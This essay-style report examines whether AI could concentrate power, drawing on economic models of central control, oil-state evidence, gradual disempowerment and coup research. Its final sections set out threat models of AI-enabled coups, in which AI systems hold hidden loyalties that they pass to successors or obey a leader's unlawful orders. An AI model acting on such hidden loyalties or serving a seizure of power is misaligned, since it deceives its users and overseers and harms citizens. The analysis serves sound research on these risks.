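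If each of the ten fields in the irrigation valley either needs water today or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A warden who can only open or close the main gate has two responses, and gets every field right in just two of those situations. If each household works its own gate, two responses per household are enough. But a warden with ten remote-controlled gates and a sensor in every field would do equally well. Ashby's law therefore rules out a controller with too few responses, or too little information to choose between them, but it doesn't favour local control as such.

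The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam applied similar reasoning to societies in his essay *Complexity Rising*. In a pure hierarchy, departments coordinate only through their superiors, so coordination across the whole organisation has to pass through the person at the top, and its collective behaviour can be no more complex than that person can handle. A single commander can march a huge army in step because all the soldiers do the same thing, but nobody can personally direct an economy with millions of different products. Bar-Yam thought this helped explain why Soviet planning failed and why large companies were turning to teams and networks.

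Bar-Yam's limit comes from the human brain, so a machine at the top would raise it. But the task would probably become harder too. If firms and households also have capable AI, they will invent new products and new ways round the rules much faster. In Ashby's terms, D would grow along with R. Whether one centre could run a society therefore depends on how far its AI is ahead of everybody else's. A government with the only superintelligence in the country would have a much easier task than one whose citizens all had something similar.

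### Headquarters and two managers

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose chapter on Hayek was discussed earlier, use a formal model to work out when central control becomes more efficient. In the model, a firm has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a franchise. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so people invest only if they expect to keep enough of what it earns. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could still do if the others walked away.

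They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. In the model, the managers can't team up without headquarters. In three of the six orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and can use only what she owns. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in two she comes last. Extra effort therefore pays her half of what it would add if she worked alone, plus a sixth of what it would add with headquarters only, plus a third of what it would add with everyone present. The last amount is the same whoever owns the cafés.

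Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α (alpha) is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could get with her own café and no headquarters. Suppose a bit more effort by one manager adds 60 coins when she works with headquarters and a single café, and α is 0.2. If she owns her café, she expects 60/6 + (0.2 × 60)/2 = 16 coins from that extra effort, leaving out the part that doesn't depend on ownership. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone, but she expects λ × 60/6 = 10λ coins. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ is above 1.6.

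In general, the managers work harder under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. It can also produce more when λ is lower, if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

All this assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If managers can't pass on their knowledge, a café is useless to headquarters without its manager, and directing both cafés together adds nothing when only one manager is present. A manager's reward for extra effort then falls to 10 coins under central ownership, compared with 16 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, so the managers should own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

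They expect AI to undermine it by making local knowledge transferable. AI systems can read old paper records, learn heuristics from transcripts of skilled people at work, and find patterns that no human had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts may now know this from sales data. Once the knowledge is transferable, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. If α is 0.2 and the coordination gain is only 30% (λ = 1.3), the condition fails and the model leaves open whether the centre wins.

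Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are N managers and headquarters can handle only K of their cafés, the sufficient condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, and about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. The calculation treats all managers alike and assumes that the coordination gain is the same however many cafés headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

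They also list conditions that favour local decisions. People may keep an advantage in reading faces, handling objects and judging rare cases with little data. Laws may break up large firms or require a human doctor or pilot, and many people may simply want a human judge. Quick local reactions may also work better in turbulent periods. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in the slides for a workshop talk on the chapter, answer that lasting human advantages conflict with the premise of very powerful AI, and that laws are a matter for politics rather than economics. The first answer is fair if the premise is superintelligence. The second leaves open whether people would choose central control, which is a large part of the question.

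Applying the model to a society instead of a firm also requires more than increasing N. In the model, the parties agree on ownership together, and a café manager who dislikes the terms can find another job. Citizens rarely choose who governs them in this way, and some can't leave.

### Knowledge can also flow outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to an earlier version of the chapter, Goldfarb objects that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise's manual often already covers the local routine, while headquarters has the difficult skills in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes those skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge.

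In the model, his objection is an increase in α, because a manager with AI can do more alone. The threshold for λ, the gain from joint direction, is 1 + 3α, so it rises from 1.6 to 2.8 if α rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept in the published chapter that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. The answer depends on whether AI raises λ faster than it raises this threshold, and nobody has measured λ or α for an economy with very powerful AI.

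Goldfarb also argues that independent businesses can get the benefits of coordination from a platform. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide payments, logistics and analysis, while millions of sellers decide what to sell. This gives sellers more power to run a business than they would otherwise have. But the platform's owner also gains power over them, because it can raise fees, change the search ranking or close an account. The outcome depends on how many platforms and AI suppliers there are. The economist Acemoglu (2023) worried that a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model, while Goldfarb expects competition and open models to limit the suppliers' power.

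### What have computers done inside firms?

Retailing provides some early evidence for centralisation. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the four-firm share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

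But concentration is weak evidence about who makes decisions, because a chain of a thousand shops may still let its managers choose their own stock. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence because their headquarters took over particular decisions, but they are only two companies, and both are striking examples of the trend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they suggest testing whether firms centralise decisions after adopting it.

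One study suggests that technology can either centralise decisions or decentralise them. For *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) surveyed manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They started from a theory in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the harder ones up. In this theory, a tool that gives workers knowledge lets them solve more problems themselves, while a tool that makes it easier to contact a superior encourages them to ask for help.

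The team compared firms' use of each kind of tool with measures of autonomy, such as how much a plant manager could invest without asking headquarters. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms that used enterprise resource planning, software that brings together data on stock, orders and production, and production workers had more in firms that used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Internal data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups. These are correlations, so firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more willing to buy software for them. Still, the pattern matches the theory and counts against any claim that information technology as a whole centralises.

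AI can be used both as an information tool and as a communication tool. A plant manager uses it for information when she asks a model how to fix a machine, while headquarters uses it for communication when it has a model read every message and sensor in the plant. The study therefore doesn't show which effect would be larger. It suggests that firms and governments can influence the result by choosing which tools to build and who gets to use them.

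### Does trade create the knowledge?

Some followers of Hayek think this discussion misses his point, because markets create knowledge as well as collect it, so a machine would have nothing to collect in advance. The economist Lynne Kiesling makes this case in response to Acemoglu in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, published in Knowledge Problem. She asks how much a can of sparkling water is worth to you. You probably can't say until you face the choice, perhaps at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or after walking five miles on a hot day. She argues that the difficulty isn't one of computing power, because nobody can get inside another person's mind.

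This is a good objection to a planner who hopes to gather everyone's preferences in a questionnaire. But prices don't show what people are thinking either. They reflect what people bought and sold, and a machine could record the same transactions, along with much else. It might predict a customer's choice before the customer had thought about it. The centre would still have to let people make real choices to learn from them, as Lange's scheme already did for consumer goods.

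Cosmos Institute adds the case of the entrepreneur. The economist Israel Kirzner told a story about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then sees that it is a plastic container of marbles she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't noticed the opportunity. Kirzner thought markets reward this kind of alertness. The story is weak evidence against AI, since a superintelligence ought to be very good at spotting unexpected uses for familiar things.

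The Sony Walkman is a harder case. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so better data about their earlier wishes would not have revealed the demand, and somebody had to try selling it. A superintelligent centre could also run such trials, and far more of them than Sony could. But Morita was at the top of a hierarchy and overruled his colleagues, so the example doesn't show that decisions inside an organisation should be local.

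It does show the value of having many independent organisations. If Sony had refused, an inventor could have gone to another company or started one. Under a single centre, one refusal would be final, however intelligent the centre was. Its owners might reject an idea because it threatened them, or because they cared about different things from the people who would have used it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself. A well-meaning centre could similarly deal with some of this by allowing independent experiments, but the experimenters would depend on its continued permission.

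### Local decisions, central aims

Even in a fully automated economy, the time signals take to travel would prevent one machine from making every decision, so other machines would have to make some on the spot. Tegmark calculated that a fast machine waiting for approval from the other side of the Earth would lose the equivalent of about four months of human thinking each time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar point about share trading and military drones, where milliseconds can matter.

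A centre could install identical copies of one AI system wherever decisions have to be fast, give them all the same goals, and let them act without waiting for orders. The warden of the valley could put a copy at each gate, where it would judge at once how much water its field needed and cut off any household that refused to pay. Old empires similarly had to delegate to distant governors, but governors had their own ambitions and local friends, and sometimes rebelled. Copies that reliably did what the centre wanted would give it the benefits of delegation with much less risk.

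Two copies might allocate the same spare water to different fields, so they would need fixed shares or regular contact. Copies that learned from local experience might gradually judge cases differently, and a flaw in the original would appear in all of them at once. These problems would make central control less exact, but they wouldn't return any decisions to the households. An economy can therefore be decentralised in the engineering sense, with many machines deciding locally, while one person or group still sets all the goals.

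### Who would benefit from an efficient centre?

More efficient central control can leave some people with less than they had before. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) illustrates this with a wholesaler and a retailer. Their joint revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts, and effort x costs each of them x²/2. At first each has essential knowledge, so they bargain and split the revenue equally. Because each pays the full cost of extra effort but keeps only half of the revenue it brings in, each chooses an effort of only 1/4. Revenue is then 1/4, and each has a surplus of 3/32 after the cost of effort.

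Then sensors and predictive software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local customers. The wholesaler no longer needs to bargain. It hires the retailer to put in the most efficient effort, 1/2, and pays just enough to cover the cost of that effort. The total surplus rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4, and the wholesaler gets all of it. The retailer works twice as hard as before and gets no surplus. She might demand a share of the gain if she could sell her knowledge, but she has nothing to sell if sales records reveal it anyway.

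Acemoglu makes the political version of this point with the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which he says killed five million people. In his account, Stalin had enough information to work out the right allocation of grain, but he used it to take as much as he could. Dictators have often been badly informed too, but more accurate figures wouldn't have saved villagers whose grain the state was determined to take.

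## Would rulers still need the people if AI did the work?

Stalin could starve Ukrainian villages, but he still needed other people to guard the grain, run the railways and work in the factories. If AI and robots did those jobs, a ruler could manage without most people's cooperation, and people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. This could happen without a coup or an unusually wicked ruler. The history of oil states supports an important part of the argument, but is much weaker evidence about countries that are already democratic.

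### What rulers have needed

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the essay that opened the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team in August 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball (2026) describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between property owners, political leaders and the people. He gives his own view, not the company's. Leaders needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the administration, and people willing to pay taxes. Ball thinks states may soon be able to use force without cooperative soldiers or police, automate much of the bureaucracy, and draw their revenue from data centres. The people might then have little or no say in the bargaining.

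Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Hume argued in a 1741 essay that this was because the governed always have force on their side. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. A sultan with obedient armed machines wouldn't have to win over even his guards, though he would still need whoever built and instructed the machines.

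Suppose a ruler and the people can gain V₁ in total if the people cooperate, and the ruler can get V₀ without them. The people can win at most V₁ − V₀ by collectively refusing to cooperate, because the ruler would rather do without them than concede more.

In the irrigation valley, each household's work costs 10 coins and adds 30 to the harvest, so the ten households together produce a net gain of 200 coins. Without them the warden gets nothing, so V₁ − V₀ is 200. Then the warden buys machines that can do each household's work for 12 coins, and claims the extra harvest. The machines yield a net 18 coins for each household they replace, or 180 in total. By refusing to work together, the households can now win at most 20 coins, or 2 each. Once the machines cost less than 10 coins per household, the households can win nothing by refusing.

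Under partial automation, rulers would still have to keep some people happy. If machines replaced a million soldiers but depended on 500 technicians, bargaining power would shift from the soldiers to the technicians, who could demand a great deal. The argument that rulers would no longer need the people therefore holds only if machines can do nearly all the essential work, including maintaining the machines.

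### Who loses, and who gains?

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies could lose their incentive to invest in people. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies offer high salaries and free meals because they compete for skilled staff. If AI brought a better return than people, these reasons would disappear. Drago and Laine compare the result with a rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. The winners would be the AI companies, the governments that tax them, and the owners of things that AI needs, such as land and energy.

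Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher for their children, but they argue that parents without incomes couldn't pay for one, and that a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have little financial reason to pay for one either.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is more concerned with the ties between social classes. A feudal lord held enormous power, but he needed peasants to grow his food, and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots. The robots grow the family's food and do its housework, so the family no longer has to sell cars to buy these things. The factory's workers lose their jobs, the government loses the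 taxes on wages, profits and sales, and measured output may fall even though the family lives as well as before.

Carvalho argues that the narrow elite who gain in this scenario would have no material reason to pay everyone else a basic income. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites conceded wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. He thinks AI could greatly reduce both threats. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says that AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

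*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence across the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems depend on human labour and judgement. For example, an official may apply a harsh rule leniently, or a police officer may refuse an order. If AI gradually replaced these people, their discretion would disappear throughout these systems, even if nobody had planned it.

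Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states as well as companies into replacing people. Changes in business can also affect politics, since a company that replaces its workers with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that would protect workers. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but make fewer of the important decisions, while in the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

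There may be no human winner in this account, because much of the power could pass to AI systems that nobody can oversee. Presidents and chief executives would also lose, so unlike Carvalho's elite, they would have a reason to stop the process, but each might be afraid to stop first.

Critics doubt these scenarios for opposite reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when AI could do office work but couldn't replace soldiers or electricians, many people would keep their leverage. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong finds it implausible that progress would halt exactly when AI could do every job but was still not dangerous, and doubts that a handful of owners would stay at roughly the same level. These are good reasons to doubt that any of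 the scenarios would unfold as written, but weaker reasons to doubt the underlying claim that people have more influence over rulers who need them.

### The evidence from oil states

Oil offers a partial test of that claim, because it gives some governments a large income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

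The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect democracy, so a gap in democracy between the two groups might not be caused by oil. Using data going back to 1800, they applied a method called fixed effects, which essentially compares each country with itself at different times. They found no general resource curse, and classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as either helped or unaffected.

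Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before roughly 1980. For most of that time there was little oil to study, with only four countries producing at least $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms, mostly in the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

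Many of the 53 countries became more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster, so the 53 don't settle the matter in Haber and Menaldo's favour. Choosing a turning point after seeing the data can mislead researchers, but Andersen and Ross got the same result with any turning point between 1982 and 1990. The nationalisations also give them an independent reason to expect a change at about that time.

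The same explanation fits what happens when oil production declines. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their production peaked. Democracy was also spreading elsewhere, but after 15 years the 36 had gained an average of 9 percentage points more on a democracy scale than other countries, and the larger producers about 20 more.

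Most of this research is about how long authoritarian governments last, rather than whether democracies survive. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy since. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine also contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is rich in minerals but has some of the world's poorest people. The LessWrong reader rightly replies that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

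Two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, are a closer match. Both were desperately poor when their long-serving rulers took over in the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to fear of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

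AI could have stronger or weaker political effects than oil. Oil revenue pays for soldiers and officials, but AI might replace them. Oil also runs out. However, an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead and can lose its profits to a cheaper competitor, while an oil field that is cheap to run can stay profitable for decades.

It also matters which government gets the money. Before the nationalisations, many countries had oil but received little of the income. Most countries could be in a similar position with AI if the profits go to a few companies in the United States and China. Carvalho points out that these companies could shift their profits to tax havens while other governments lose income tax from displaced workers. Those governments would be short of money, and would hardly be independent of their people in the way Saudi Arabia's rulers are.

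### Did mass armies give people rights?

Rulers have also made concessions to get soldiers. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes the summary of a working paper by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni. From the late eighteenth century, states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, who had to be willing to fight and endure a war. In the economists' account, elites responded by taking less for themselves and providing more public goods. They also tried to make the population more alike so that people would identify with the nation, which was a new kind of control.

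In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied why armies grew and shrank, using data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded that nineteenth-century railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth century. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the nation in arms, was a turning point in the number of men mobilised. These findings support the first half of the argument, that technology decides how many soldiers a ruler needs, but the study doesn't measure what soldiers got in return for serving.

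The evidence is mixed on whether people's political rights depend on their rulers needing them as soldiers. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Many European democracies have since given up conscription without becoming less democratic as a result. The Soviet Union had millions of conscripts and no free elections. Being needed as soldiers evidently doesn't guarantee people political rights, and they can keep their rights once they are no longer needed.

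This is only modestly reassuring, because governments that stopped conscripting people still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and their professional soldiers could still refuse to fire on a crowd. AI might remove all these needs within a few decades, a change no country has been through.

### Must labour's share of income fall?

Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century. They expect this share to fall towards zero if AI replaces human labour. (Carvalho writes that labour's share has already fallen dramatically as companies moved production abroad and weakened trade unions. Estimates vary with the period and with how economists count the earnings of the self-employed.)

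Whether workers' share must fall depends on whether machines can do all of a job or only part of it. If looking after a patient takes 100 coins of human care and 100 of paperwork, and AI does the paperwork for 1 coin, the carer's share of the cost rises from 50% to about 99%. But if a robot can also provide the care for 5 coins, the carer can't charge much more than 5, except to patients who insist on a person.

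Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. In the standard model where σ is constant, labour's share of income rises as machines multiply if σ is below 1, stays fixed if σ equals 1, and falls towards zero if σ is above 1. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones have used similar reasoning to argue that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold back growth and keep labour's share from collapsing.

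That is a good reason not to expect the share to collapse soon. It is a weaker reason if superintelligence is combined with capable robots, because there would then be few essential tasks that machines couldn't do. The theory of comparative advantage predicts that people could still find work at whatever they were relatively least bad at, but it doesn't imply that they would earn enough to live on.

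People's abilities could also decline before AI overtakes them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make worthless. Carvalho fears that human productivity could collapse as a result, so that AI would surpass it partly because it had fallen.

A fall in labour's share of national income doesn't have to make workers poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, workers' total income would double, but they would have much less bargaining power. The share is only a rough guide to that power, since a small group of dockers can stop a country's trade. However, a strike is a weak threat if machines can replace the strikers the next day.

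### Could votes, law and ownership take labour's place?

People who have no economic leverage can still have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Shareholders can collect dividends without working because the law entitles them to. If everyone were in the position of a well-protected pensioner or shareholder, losing work might not matter very much.

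Ball doesn't think written rights are enough. He calls them "parchment barriers", James Madison's phrase, and warns that people could keep voting while losing real influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, other systems would apply the laws, and voters could no longer follow or challenge the result.

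The pensioner's position is safe only while officials count votes honestly and carry out court orders, even when the government would rather they didn't. If one leader could instruct all the machines that did this work, votes and property titles would count only if that leader allowed it. Law is more likely to survive if several independent institutions control the machines, so that a court, for example, could stop the tax system from carrying out an unlawful order. Ball prefers this kind of balance, in which no person or small group can dominate the rest, to the most radical decentralisation possible. Timing probably matters too, as it seems to have for the European assemblies that survived the growth of strong states.

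Spreading ownership could also replace wages. If each household in the valley owned one of the new machines, it would earn 18 coins without working, almost as much as the 20 it used to earn from labour. Norway's oil fund does something similar on a national scale, though the state owns it and citizens can't sell their part. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund. Governments could build such funds from shares in AI companies or taxes on those companies.

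In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered whether everybody might receive a slice of a future model's compute, the processing time on which AI runs, to use, sell or give away. This could empower people more than cash would, because they could use the AI for their own projects. But whoever ran the data centres could cut them off, just as a treasury could stop paying a dividend. Shares that people hold in their own names would be harder to take away quietly, though owners who needed money might sell them.

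Other proposals try to strengthen politics directly. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose averting AI catastrophes, spreading AI capability so that people stay productive, and making institutions more democratic. They doubt that elections and parliaments can adapt well enough, and recommend standing citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. Carvalho would also fill some seats in the legislature by lot. He considers competition policy the most important economic measure, and thinks it should limit how much of the economy a company controls instead of focusing on consumers' welfare. He also wants advanced countries outside the United States to develop their own AI.

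An assembly chosen by lot is harder for the rich to groom or finance in advance, but it would have no means of its own to enforce its decisions and would depend on the same officials or machines as everyone else. Voluntary promises are weaker still. Drago and Laine note that OpenAI set up a structure to share its profits above a certain limit with the world, then moved to loosen that limit. Measures therefore probably have the best chance if they become law while governments still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, because people then still have something to bargain with.

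### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries compared 24 risks from AI. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

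Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49. The difference is far too small to rank the four. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments continued as before, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 25%. When they chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

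With pragmatic and affordable countermeasures, the chance fell from 18% to 11% for concentrated power and from 17% to 7% for competitive races. The experts may therefore consider concentrated power harder to deal with. One of them argued that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures can do little about that.

Between 34 and 163 of the 272 experts judged the severity of each risk, because they rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject and often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. About four-fifths of the sample came from Europe or North America.

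The category also covers much more than the argument that rulers would no longer need the people. It combines concentration of power with unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of rich technology companies. The forecasts stop in 2030, when rulers will probably still need many soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

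## Could a small group use AI to seize power?

A small group can take over a country only if enough soldiers and officials go along, and many attempts have failed because too few did. AI that could do those people's jobs might gradually deprive whole populations of their leverage, as described above, but it could also let plotters take power in days or months. Nobody is known to have carried out a coup this way, so the evidence comes from past coups, economic models, and how quickly AI developers overtake one another.

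### Why refusals can stop a coup

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to end up on the same side as the others. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the two usual views of coups, as battles that the stronger side wins and as violent elections in which officers back the side they prefer.

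The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers in the middle of a coup can hardly tell whether it will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Suppose an officer gains 2 points if he ends up on the winning side and loses 8 if he ends up on the losing side. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 2p − 8(1 − p) and resisting is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p. An officer who doesn't care who governs therefore joins if p is above 0.5. One who hates the plotters, and so loses another 4 points by joining, still joins if p is above 0.7.

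Each officer's beliefs about the others therefore matter more than his own wishes. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is information that everyone has and knows everyone else has. A broadcast from the national radio station is a good way to create it, because each officer hears that the plotters have the station and knows the other officers have heard it too. Singh found that coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters could make victory look inevitable. Part of that correlation may arise because plotters often look in control when they already have control.

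A coup can also fail because of what soldiers believe. The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry. But the KGB's elite Alpha unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, other units wavered, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, enough members got in to vote the decree down, and martial law ended after about six hours.

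Coup attempts used to be common. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one, as did 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia, according to Lawfare's review of Singh's book. They have been much rarer in rich, long-established democracies, probably in part because officers there expect each other to refuse to join.

### What AI would change

Replacing only part of the army with machines could upset this balance. Suppose a country has ten garrisons and a coup needs six of them. Each commander thinks that each of the others will join with probability 30%. He therefore puts the chance that at least six of the other nine will join at about 2.5%, so every commander stays loyal. Then suppose that machines under the plotters' control run five of the garrisons. The plotters need only one more, and each of the five remaining commanders puts the chance that at least one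 of the other four will join at 76%, which is high enough that even an officer who hates the plotters would join.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The most straightforward is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. A president could replace officers and civil servants with systems that obey the president rather than the constitution. This could look like an ordinary efficiency drive until the president gave an unlawful order and nobody was left to refuse it. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discussed the paper with podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

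AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses them while secretly favouring someone else, such as a person at the company that built them. This would be more dangerous than a single disloyal general, because thousands of copies could share the same loyalty. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they might also pass this loyalty on to them.

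The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. For a few months, the leaders of an AI project might have the equivalent of millions of excellent strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the rest of the world had nothing comparable. They could use the AI to plan a coup, break into military systems or design new weapons. A company might also keep its best model for internal use without outsiders knowing that it existed.

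These factors would help different people. A head of government already commands the army, so an openly loyal AI workforce might be enough to seize power. A company's chief executive has no army and would have to rely on hidden loyalties or a large technical lead. That would make a plot harder both to carry out and to detect in advance.

Plotters could also use AI without armed machines. Singh's findings suggest that a convincing fake video of the army chief surrendering might help make a coup look inevitable. This would probably work less well once officers expected fakes, but they might then also disbelieve a real appeal from the government.

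All of this requires machines that can reliably do jobs people still do. Armed forces are slow to buy and test new equipment, and today's AI can't run a garrison. The danger would grow as governments automated their armies and civil services, and it could become serious well before they finished.

### When does a lead become decisive?

Taking over one country is much easier than overcoming all the others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined an actor with a "decisive strategic advantage" as one that has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an actor could form a singleton if it chose to.

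Whether a lead in AI gives anyone this advantage depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every D months and one developer is L months ahead, its system is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its nearest rival's. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, but 64 times if it doubles every month. Bostrom therefore thought a single winner was likely if the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks. If it took decades, he expected several projects to make the transition at the same time, because rivals would have time to copy ideas, hire staff and buy computers.

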